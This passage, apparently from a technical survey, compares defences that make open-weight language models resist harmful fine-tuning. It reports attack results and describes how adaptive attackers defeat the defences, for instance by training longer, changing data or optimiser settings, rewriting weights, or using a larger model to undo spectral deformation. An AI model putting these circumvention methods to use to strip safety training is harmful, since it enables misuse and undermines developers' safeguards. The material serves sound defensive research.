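Nobody seems to have tested the gate on matched models with and without filtered pretraining data. Huang and colleagues used two models, one of which was Llama 3. Its pretraining data had probably been filtered to some extent, since Maiwald and colleagues list it among the production models whose developers filter. But without an unfiltered version of the same model for comparison, Huang and colleagues' results can't show how the filtering affected the gate.

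There also appears to be no study that tests the gate and pretraining data filtering against the same attack. The closest studies compare filtering with circuit breakers, RMU and other unlearning methods. The published figures for the gate and for filtering can't be compared directly, because the attacks used different data and had different goals. Huang and colleagues' attacker used about a hundred question-and-answer pairs, which the gate recognised, to try to make the model comply with harmful requests, while the attacker in *Deep Ignorance* used thousands of papers to try to teach the model the missing knowledge.

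In principle, the two defences should complement each other. If an attacker got past the blocking with a few dozen harmful questions, a filtered model would comply but would have little specialised knowledge. To test this, researchers would need four versions of the same model (one with neither defence, one with each defence alone, and one with both) and would have to attack each version with harmful requests and with scientific text.

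A gate on a filtered model also needs hidden states that distinguish the forbidden subject from others, even though the model has hardly seen it. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that they would. Simple classifiers could tell medical tokens from others nearly as well with the filtered models' hidden states as with the unfiltered model's, but they did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models' hidden states seem to indicate that a text is unfamiliar but contain little information about its topic, so a gate might block harmless virology along with the dangerous kind.

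Filtering can also affect the refusals the gate is meant to preserve. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model pretrained on data with placeholders for medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered one and refused twice as many medical questions. The model pretrained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, which a gate would not correct.

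## Comparison with defences built into the weights

Developers cannot filter a trained model's pretraining data without starting again, but they can train the model further so that harmful fine-tuning works poorly. Weight-level defences do this by changing the parameters, their gradients or the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the weights). They don't mark out a region of hidden states, and most don't rely on a separate component staying in place.

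Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen recent defences by how they are meant to thwart an attacker. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others are meant to let it learn but make it lose its general ability in the process.

### Training against a simulated attack

A developer can attack the model during safety training and adjust its weights until the attack works less well. Many methods of this kind minimise a loss of the form

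$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for refusing harmful requests and answering others. $\theta'$ is the weights after the simulated attack, $R$ is a penalty on the attacked model's behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of that penalty.

TAR, the best-known early version for large language models, works like the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues. An inner loop attacks a copy of the model, and an outer loop adjusts the original weights to make the attack less effective. Every outer update needs a fresh attack, so long simulated attacks quickly require too much compute.

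Booster simulates only one small step and penalises the resulting drop in the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss and $\rho$ is the length of the step, the drop is

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}\right) \approx \rho\,\lVert g \rVert$$

so the penalty favours weights where the harmful gradient is short. With $g = (3, 4)$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5. If training moves the model to where $g = (0.3, 0.4)$, the same step gains only 0.05. As with gradient sealing, the short gradient is a true derivative that needs no special rule, but it is short only near the released weights.

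*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also limits the influence of harmful gradients. Before release, it applies a penalty like Booster's and trains the model to give a generic refusal even after the simulated step. During later fine-tuning, it changes how much each example counts. This reweighting serves a similar purpose to the gate, but only a provider that runs the training can apply it.

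AntiDote simulates the attacker with a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the model's hidden states and generates a harmful low-rank patch, the kind of small correction that LoRA learns. The developer alternates between training the hypernetwork to make more harmful patches and training the model to withstand them. This training includes only low-rank changes, while an attacker may update all the weights.

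### Scaling up the simulated attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) aims to resist full fine-tuning by simulating longer attacks. To make them affordable, its method, PATCHER, uses each one many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, called the attack vector $\delta$. For the next 1,000 updates it then minimises

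$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha$ is 0.5. After 15 rounds, PATCHER has run 4,500 steps of simulated attack. A fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence updates would have taken 4.5 million.

A model with one weight shows the trade-off. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = \theta^2/2$, and suppose the attack always adds 4 to $\theta$. Ordinary safety training leaves $\theta$ at 0, and the attack moves it to 4, where the loss is 8. PATCHER's loss is lowest at $\theta = -2$. The attack then moves the weight only to 2, where the loss is 2, but the loss before the attack has also risen from 0 to 2. An attack twice as long moves the weight to 6 and the loss to 18. In a network with billions of weights, training may find values at which $\delta$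 does little damage and the loss before the attack rises less.

In the main experiment, the attacker updated all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 2,000 steps, using 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for three sources of harmful training data:

| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
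|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

The paper reports the fall from 56.0% to 18.2% as a 67.5% reduction. PATCHER's simulated attacks also used BeaverTails, and the defence helped much less against Toxic-DPO. With that dataset, its advantage over ordinary training was larger on two other sets of test requests, at about 10 and 14 points. The older defences' poor results are harder to interpret, because those defences may not suit full fine-tuning or might have done better with different settings for this small model.

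Simulating 50 steps gave little protection. Robustness improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off. Using each attack vector for 500 updates instead of 1,000 lowered the AdvBench rate after the BeaverTails attack from 18.2% to 11.0%. The main results use 1,000 updates, which takes less compute but protects less. The protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training, 2.5 for TAR and 3.32 for Booster. Running the simulated attacks and the defence at the same time reduced PATCHER's time to 1.55 hours, but used 91 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 35 for ordinary training.

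The method also made the model harder to manipulate through its prompts. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a request, fell from 53.5% to 15.0%. The gate cannot do this because it does not change the model's answers.

### Why uneven curvature slows training

Other defences try to make harmful training need more steps. Consider a harmful loss that depends on two weights:

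$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100\,a^2 + 0.1\,b^2)$$

With step size $\eta$, each gradient descent update multiplies $a$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $b$ by $1 - 0.1\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.02, $a$ overshoots zero and lands farther from it than before, so training diverges. At $\eta = 0.01$, $a$ reaches zero in one step, but $b$ shrinks by only 0.1% per step. The steep direction limits the step size, which slows progress in the shallow one.

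The condition number $\kappa$ measures how uneven the curvature is. It is the largest singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, divided by the smallest. Here that is $100/0.1 = 1{,}000$. After $t$ steps, the fraction of $b$ that remains is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \approx e^{-t/\kappa}$$

so reducing it to a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes about $\kappa \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the logarithm is about 6.9. A condition number of 10 therefore requires about 69 steps and one of 1,000 about 6,900.

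A useful defence has to raise $\kappa$ for harmful tasks only. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* presents a method, called CONDNUM in later work, that is meant to raise $\kappa$ for the harmful task and lower it for a benign one. The theory covers an attacker who freezes the model and trains only a linear output layer on its features. If the features are also a linear function of the input, given by a matrix $\theta$, the Hessian is $\theta^{\mathsf T} K \theta$, where $K$ summarises the training data.

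Suppose the benign data have $K = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the harmful data have $K = \text{diag}(1, 4)$. Both condition numbers are 4. Choosing $\theta = \text{diag}(1, 2)$ gives $\text{diag}(4, 4)$ for the benign task and $\text{diag}(1, 16)$ for the harmful one, so the benign $\kappa$ falls to 1 and the harmful $\kappa$ rises to 16. If both datasets had $K = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, every $\theta$ would give the two tasks the same condition number. More generally, the paper finds that no $\theta$ can achieve both aims when the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly.

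Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful prompts and mathematics problems share many of their main directions in language models. This overlap is a more serious problem for CONDNUM than for the gate, because CONDNUM needs the main directions to differ, while the gate can still use small differences elsewhere.

In a linear model of house prices, CONDNUM raised the harmful condition number 19-fold and cut the benign one to about a twentieth of its original value. In two image classifiers, the harmful condition number rose by a factor of 2.4 to 21. By the formula above, even the largest of these increases would make an attack take only about 21 times as long. The experiments did not include language models.

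### Why a large condition number can fail

The formula gives the time needed to bring the weights close to their best values, but an attacker cares about the model's behaviour. In the two-weight example, if $a$ and $b$ both start at 1, the loss is 50.05. One step reduces it to about 0.05, a drop of 99.9%, even though $\kappa$ is 1,000 and $b$ has barely moved.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes this criticism in general form. It bounds the remaining loss using both the condition number and the size of the gradients, and concludes that a defender must also keep the gradients on harmful examples small. Its method, BECON, combines a penalty like Booster's with terms meant to raise $\kappa$. A language model's Hessian is far too large to compute, so BECON divides harmful examples into small groups, compares the sizes of their gradients, and trains the model to increase the largest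 and reduce the smallest. Increasing the largest works against the Booster-like penalty.

Even so, the condition-number terms and the gradient penalty worked best together. In a test where a fifth of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful with ordinary safety training. The condition-number terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the gradient penalty alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

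BECON was less durable against an attacker who trained Llama-2-7B on harmful data alone:

| Defence | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |

The model also became worse at some legitimate tasks. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.3% to 71.7%. After benign fine-tuning on mathematics, the model scored 16.0% instead of 18.2%, although it learned to classify news articles better than the original.

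Researchers disagree over whether to flatten the harmful loss. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that reducing curvature alone is unlikely to work, because a flatter surface lets the attacker take larger steps. BECON's results fit this concern. With five epochs of training, a fivefold increase in the attacker's step size raised the share of harmful answers from 1.0% to 34.3%.

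### Spectral deformation and its limits

Rosati and colleagues therefore make the surface steeper. Suppose a network multiplies a number by a weight of 1. Replacing that weight with two in a row, 1,000 and 0.001, leaves the output the same, but raising the second weight by 0.001 now doubles the output. The largest curvature is about a million, so ordinary gradient descent diverges at step sizes above about 0.000002. The same limit applies to a weight elsewhere with a curvature of 1, which would need about 6.9 million steps by the earlier formula.

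Spectral deformation, or SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of selected weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. Applying SpecDef to a model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with $\alpha$ up to a billion, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most about one point.

The researchers then tried to retrain a version of this model from which another method had removed hazardous biology knowledge. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, training broke down almost immediately at every step size they tested. Optimisers that take curvature into account did not reliably get around the defence.

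A factor that is too small can help the attacker, because it makes gradients larger without making training diverge. In one harmful fine-tuning test, the undefended model reached the target level of harmfulness in about 293 steps. With a factor of $\alpha = 1{,}000$, training ended after about 33 steps on average. At least one of the three runs broke down, but the average harmfulness was still above the target.

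SpecDef also blocks benign fine-tuning. It makes the curvature steep for all data, so someone adapting the model to legal documents would have the same trouble as an attacker. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later methods could make it steep only for particular kinds of data.

Their most important result is a limit on defences of this kind. Under standard assumptions about the network and its data, they prove that a defender must change the weight matrices to raise curvature without bound while preserving the model's outputs. They also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo such a change by using a larger model. If the defender has raised a matrix's largest singular value to $M$, the attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$ with a model roughly $k$ times as large. For example, a model roughly three times as large is enough to reduce it from 1,000,000 to 100.

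In a test of this result on a model with 360 million parameters, which SpecDef had already more than doubled in size, undoing the defence took about 4 times as many parameters as the defended model had for $\alpha = 100{,}000$, and about 10 times as many for $\alpha = 10{,}000{,}000$. Making the defence a hundred times stronger therefore increased the required size by a factor of only about 2.5.

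Rosati and colleagues conclude that these methods can reduce accidental harm and deter attackers with little skill or computing power, but cannot provide security against well-resourced attackers. The theorem does not cover the gate, which discards gradients instead of slowing descent, but the gate has a similar weakness. Both kinds of defence aim to leave the model's outputs unchanged, so an equally capable model without the defence exists, and the attacker only has to recover it.

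### Holding training close to its starting point

Slowing an attack does not help much against someone who can keep training. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) presents CLAMP, a method designed to limit an attack's progress over thousands of updates by making harmful training locally contractive.

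An update rule $F$ is contractive in some region if it always brings two sets of weights closer together:

$$\lVert F(\theta_1) - F(\theta_2) \rVert \le c\,\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert, \qquad c < 1$$

Each step is then at most $c$ times as long as the one before. If the first step has length 0.1 and $c = 0.9$, the total distance can't exceed $0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + \dots = 1$, however long the attacker trains. If harmful behaviour starts further away than that, the attack never reaches it.

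This would be stronger than a delay, but only while the weights stay in the region and the attacker uses the same update rule. Different data, step sizes or optimisers give a different $F$. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that such departures substantially weakened both CLAMP and CONDNUM.

*Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* is motivated by the concern that protection based on condition numbers may not last. Its method aims to trap harmful training at a poor solution. Rosati and colleagues are sceptical of relying on bad local minima because these are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and random noise in training can move a model out of them.

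### Making harmful training destroy the model

Self-destruction methods are meant to leave an attacker with a useless model even if the attack makes it comply. Henderson and colleagues used the term for models that are a poor starting point for a harmful task. Newer methods are designed to damage the model's general ability during the attack.

SEAM trains the gradient of the harmful loss, $g_h$, to oppose the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks, $g_c$. A small step on harmful data changes the ordinary loss by approximately

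$$-\eta\, g_h \cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the ordinary loss rises. For example, if $g_h = (1, 2)$, $g_c = (1, -3)$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the dot product is −5, and the step lowers the harmful loss by 0.05 and raises the ordinary loss by the same amount. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss before release, so it combines self-destruction with ordinary resistance.

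Two goals can be compatible even when their gradients oppose each other. In this example, reducing the first weight lowers both losses. Only exactly opposite gradients would rule out such a step. The trap therefore works only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient alone.

CTRAP simulates an attack by taking one harmful fine-tuning step from the current weights. It trains the model so that, after this step, the model would answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The released model behaves normally, and benign fine-tuning is not supposed to trigger this collapse. Booster simulates the same kind of step but penalises harmful progress instead of rewarding the loss of general ability.

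SDD needs no simulated attack. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, such as gardening advice in response to a question about making a weapon. Fine-tuning on harmful answers has to undo this behaviour, and undoing it is intended to damage the model's ability to follow instructions. It is not obvious why it would, since harmful fine-tuning rewards answers that fit the question and might instead improve that ability.

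Self-destruction, if it works, is worth more to the defender than delay because it leaves the attacker without a useful model. It also makes mistakes more harmful. A toxicologist's training example that the gate wrongly blocks has no effect on the protected layers, but if the same data triggered a collapse, the toxicologist could lose the whole fine-tuned model.

### Hidden-state blocking and weight-level defences compared

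The defences require different things of the developer and fail in different ways:

| Defence | What separates harmful from benign training | Protected component | Computing before release | Effect on benign fine-tuning | What the attacker is expected to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Each example's hidden states | Threshold rule | A few hundred examples and one matrix | Blocks up to 31% of harmless examples | Use recognisable examples and leave the gate alone |
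| Simulated attacks | Similarity to the rehearsed attack | None | 1.5 to 3.3 times ordinary safety training | Usually small in published tests | Train much as the developer did |
| Condition number and CLAMP | How harmful and benign tasks shape the loss | None | Retraining with extra gradient calculations | Varies, with some loss of accuracy | Use a similar update rule and a limited budget |
| SpecDef | Nothing | None, but the weights must stay in their released form | Seconds | Blocks it | Train the released weights directly |
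| Self-destruction | Conflict between harmful and ordinary gradients | None | Retraining, with a simulated step in CTRAP | Could damage the model if triggered by mistake | Follow the harmful gradient without repairing the damage |

The gate evaluates each training example separately, so in a mixed dataset it can block the harmful examples and let the model train normally on the rest. Most weight-level defences cannot do this after release, because they make weight updates in some directions less effective whether the example is harmful or benign. However, a gated model trains normally on a harmful example with unfamiliar hidden states, while a weight-level defence may still resist it if the example's gradient resembles the ones used in the defence.

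Long training on the same harmful examples weakens weight-level defences but not an intact gate. However, weight-level defences are designed for an attacker who can change any parameter, which is a more realistic assumption for an openly downloadable model.

A developer could use both kinds of defence, for instance by training the model to resist simulated attacks and then building a gate for the retrained model. The retraining might slow the model's learning from examples that the gate misses, and it would still protect the model if an attacker removed the gate.

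The two groups overlap. RepNoise and gradient sealing work through hidden states or the inputs to activation functions, but a developer installs them by changing ordinary weights. AntiDote generates its weight patches from hidden states, and CONDNUM relies on the directions of the features a model computes. KT-IPA removes harmful information from hidden states and also trains against a simulated attacker.

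## Attackers who change their method after release

Most of the defences described so far work best against the attacks their developers expected. The gate blocked every harmful example when the attacker trained on the defender's own collection. PATCHER, which simulates attacks during safety training, helped most against data from the same source as the simulated attacks. Someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to keep to the data or methods the developers expected.

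### The defender moves first

A developer must choose a defence before release and cannot change it in copies already downloaded. The attacker can then study the finished model and choose the data, training objective, optimiser and number of updates. The developer also has to build the defence from something finite, such as a few hundred harmful examples, a simulated attack of a certain length or a limit on how far the hidden states may move. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the protection is not guaranteed to hold beyond those examples or limits, because nothing enforces it after release.

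Preparing for a longer attack doesn't solve this, because the attacker can respond by training for longer still. Let $H(\theta, a)$ be how harmful the model is after attack $a$ on the released weights $\theta$. If the developer prepared for the attacks in a set $\mathcal{A}_0$, and the attacker can choose from a larger set $\mathcal{A}$ that contains it, then

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(\theta, a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_0} H(\theta, a)$$

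If the worst attack the defender planned for brings harmfulness to 0.05 and an unplanned one brings it to 0.50, only the 0.50 matters to an attacker who can find the unplanned attack.

The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be zero. Defences sometimes work against attacks that nobody planned for. RepNoise, for example, held up against kinds of harm that its developers had left out, though not against examples from another collection. So we know from the argument that a test against the planned attack is not enough, but we need experiments to measure how much protection is left against other attacks.

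A guarantee must therefore specify the attacks it covers. Rosati and colleagues add a condition for guarantees based on how much information about the harmful data remains in the weights. That amount is a property of the whole process of sampling data and training a model, so the guarantee must also specify whether it holds for every released model, only on average, or with some stated probability.

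Researchers had already met this problem with adversarial examples, where many defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Zloczower and colleagues recall advice from that field to keep lengthening an attack until its success rate stops rising, because few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated attacks on RepNoise and TAR with modest changes, such as a different random seed, training program or data. According to Zloczower and colleagues, these changes overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. Qi and colleagues warn that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models. The gate's designers do this by assuming a partially protected release, but such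 a claim only helps a developer whose attackers fit the assumption.

### Four pictures of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues found that the losses used in fifteen recent defences follow four templates. In the table, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the loss for refusing harmful requests and answering others well, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on harmful answers.

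| Template | Loss | What the defence prepares for | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$ | Disturbances $\delta$ of limited size | Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} - \beta \mathcal{L}_h + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}$ | The hidden states that harmful text produces before release | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
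| Look-ahead | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | Attacks like the simulated one that leads to $\theta'$ | Booster, Antibody, TAR, MLAC, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling trap | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ | Training that follows the link between harmful progress and lost ability | SEAM, SDD |

$R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the hidden states of harmful text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}$ creates the link in the last row. MLAC is the method Henderson and colleagues used to make self-destructing models. VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and emphasises the examples on which the model currently does worst. SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights in a similar way while suppressing unwanted knowledge. LoX strengthens the main directions in which safety training moved the weights and needs no further training.

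The robust basin is the simplest example of a defense that can fail because it covers only a limited distance from the released weights. Suppose a model keeps refusing as long as its weights stay within a distance of 1 from their released values, and each harmful update moves them 0.01 in the same direction. After 100 updates the weights reach the edge of the basin, and the loss places no constraint on the model's behavior beyond it. The model might still refuse there, but the developer has no particular reason to expect it.

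The categories are less distinct than the table suggests. For example, Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote as a robust-basin method but discuss it with the look-ahead defences because it trains the model against generated attacks.

The gate is not among the fifteen. It fits none of the templates, because its developer computes a matrix instead of minimising a loss. The developer still builds it from a finite set of examples and the hidden states the model produced before release. But the threshold rule keeps acting after release while it stays in place, so the claim that nothing enforces the protection is too strong for an intact gate.

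### Results after longer training

Zloczower and colleagues tested the argument by changing only the length of the attack. They applied Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on the same harmful examples at three intensities, which gave 72 runs. An automatic judge read the answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was for the request. A set of 600 multiple-choice questions measured general capability.

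In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference.

The count of 72 out of 72 sounds stronger than it is, because a rise of 0.022 also counts. The capability scores show how much the outcomes differed at the highest intensity:

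| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine on Llama-2 failed completely, since the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker got a model that scored about as well as guessing on tests that mostly offer four options. Only VAA on Zephyr clearly kept harmfulness low, and it did so at all three intensities. But the defended Zephyr started with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so legitimate users would have had a much less capable model.

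Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases the defences delay harmful training. Their curves suggest that the delay was often short. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model. The researchers didn't measure whether the weights had left the protected region by the time harmfulness began to rise, so the results are consistent with their explanation but don't confirm it.

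The experiments used one dataset, one training objective and a single run for each combination. Zloczower and colleagues tested no information-removal defence, so it is unknown whether RepNoise would withstand this attack. Even VAA on Zephyr might have failed under a longer attack than those they tested.

### Departing from the planned attack

Li and colleagues, who found that CLAMP and CONDNUM weaken under changed conditions, kept the length of the attack fixed and varied other things. They tested four defences that developers apply before release, mostly on image generators and image classifiers. IMMA, for example, trains an image generator against a simulated attacker so that later training can't easily teach it a particular artist's style. MIMA does the same for several artists at once.

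Their protection score compares how well the harmful training works on the original model and on the protected one:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{U(\text{original}) - U(\text{protected})}{U(\text{original})}$$

Here $U$ is how well the model performs the unwanted task after training. If the original model reaches a style similarity of 0.60 and the protected one reaches 0.45, the score is 25. A score of zero means the protection made no difference, and a negative score means the protected model learned the task better than the original.

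Li and colleagues varied the data, the training settings and the starting point. An attacker changes the starting point by rewriting the released weights before training in a way that leaves the model's answers the same. As the toy models in earlier sections showed, two sets of weights can give identical answers and still learn at very different speeds. These are the scores for two of the five artists, with the strongest version of each change except where the note says otherwise:

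| Defence and artist | Planned attack | Different data | Different training settings | Altered starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA, Thomas Kinkade | 18.43 | 6.23 | 0.75 | 4.81 |
| IMMA, Kelly McKernan | 23.57 | −1.53 | 3.54 | 12.91 |
| CLAMP, Thomas Kinkade | 30.52 | 14.23 | 8.76 | 7.01 |
| CLAMP, Kelly McKernan | 37.18 | 31.92 | 23.76 | 16.91 |

The data column combines several changes. For CLAMP and Kelly McKernan, one of those changes alone lowered the score slightly further, to 29.88.

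All three kinds of change lowered the score for every artist, with both defences. MIMA did worst when the training settings changed, with its average score falling from 20.77 to −5.30. But sometimes much of the protection remained. CLAMP kept most of its score for Kelly McKernan when only the data changed, and CONDNUM's score on one set of vehicle photographs fell from about 36 to 26.55.

After training on ordinary harmful examples, three small language models protected with CLAMP gave harmful answers to between 0.56% and 4.81% of new requests. After training on examples tailored to the protected model, the range was 59.84% to 82.34%. For one of the three, however, the published figures imply that the ordinary attack barely worked even on the undefended model, which gave harmful answers to only about 6% of requests. The tailored examples raised that rate to about 58% for the undefended model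 and about 60% for the protected one, so they were a stronger attack on both, and CLAMP's relative advantage disappeared.

Li and colleagues also tried to prepare IMMA for a change in the data by building the defence on five different captions for the artist's pictures instead of one. With one caption, the average score across five artists fell from 20.0 to 9.1 when the attacker described the style without naming the artist. With five captions, it fell from 18.8 to 8.8, so the extra captions did not help.

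All five captions contained the artist's name, though, so the defender had prepared for a different kind of variation from the one the attacker used. A defence built on descriptions without names might have done better. The researchers found that IMMA's changes to the weights reacted far more strongly to the protected artist's name than to other artists' names, so the defence apparently depended more on the name than on the style. A gate could similarly respond to the phrasing of harmful requests instead of their content. In a separate test, training the defence with the attacker's step size didn't restore the protection either.

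A defender can also cause the mismatch. When Li and colleagues built CONDNUM's protection from synthetic images instead of real ones, its score fell from 20.99 to 6.71 for recognising car models and from 5.61 to −4.98 for flowers. Developers who cannot collect real examples of the misuse they fear would be in this position.

### A search for the most damaging attack

*TamperBench*, a standard test set, tests attacks more systematically. The researchers tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, searching in each case for the settings that made the model most harmful. They counted a result only if the attacked model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The attacks included training on harmless data and a method that disturbs hidden states without changing the weights.

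For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmless training also raised harmfulness in many cases, with little loss of ability. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to attack as versions with 8 billion.

The 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. The TAR version had the lowest worst-case harmfulness of these, 0.12 below the undefended model's. But it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so an attack on the TAR version had to preserve very little ability to count.

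The researchers then built seven defences themselves on each of three models. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. On two of the models, Booster, SDD and two other defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level.

*TamperBench* covers more attacks than the studies of single defences, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case analysis that also includes pruning, compression, merging with other models and training a new model on the released one's outputs. It also states that existing safeguards typically fail across that range.

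Attackers may not need to train the model, since *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both argue that safeguards against fine-tuning still let attackers manipulate a model in other ways.

### Why a constraint leaves other routes open

*Safety Anchor* attributes these failures to the surplus of weights in a large language model. The model has far more weights than it needs for any one behaviour, so many different settings produce the same behaviour. A defence that blocks some of these settings leaves others available, and training will find one that lowers the harmful loss without violating the defence's constraint.

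Suppose a model has two weights that start at $(0, 0)$, and only the second weight affects how harmful the model is. A defence keeps the weights within 0.9 of their starting point. The points $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ both satisfy that limit, but the model is harmless at the first point and harmful at the second. The weights can move from one point to the other along a circle, staying 0.9 from the start throughout.

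The researchers observed something similar when they trained a real model on harmful examples while holding its weights close to their original values. Between two checkpoints, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance from the original weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88. In a second test, they limited the movement of the hidden states instead. Harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%, while the average movement stayed at about 35, less than benign training produces.

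In a third test, they confined harmful training to randomly chosen parts of the weight space, and harmful behaviour came back in every trial. They conclude that harmful directions are everywhere. But each trial still left thousands of numbers free to change in every weight matrix it touched, so the result shows that many parts of the weight space can be used to restore harmful behaviour, but not that any single direction would be enough.

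These tests refute the idea that a small total movement keeps a model safe. They don't show that every constraint on hidden states must fail, and the paper's own defence is such a constraint. It relies on the output layer, which scores each possible next token $t$ by

$$\text{score}(t) = h \cdot w_t$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state at the end of the prompt and $w_t$ is a fixed vector for the token. However the earlier layers change, they can affect the answer only through $h$. Safety Bottleneck Regularization therefore records the final hidden states for a few harmful prompts, called anchors, in the original model. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for moving away from them:

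$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert h(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of anchors. Suppose the vector for a refusing token is $(1, 0)$ and the vector for a complying one is $(0, 1)$. With $h = (3, 1)$, the refusing token scores 3 and the complying one scores 1. Harmful training might reverse these scores by moving $h$ to $(1, 3)$, but that would add $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to the squared distance.

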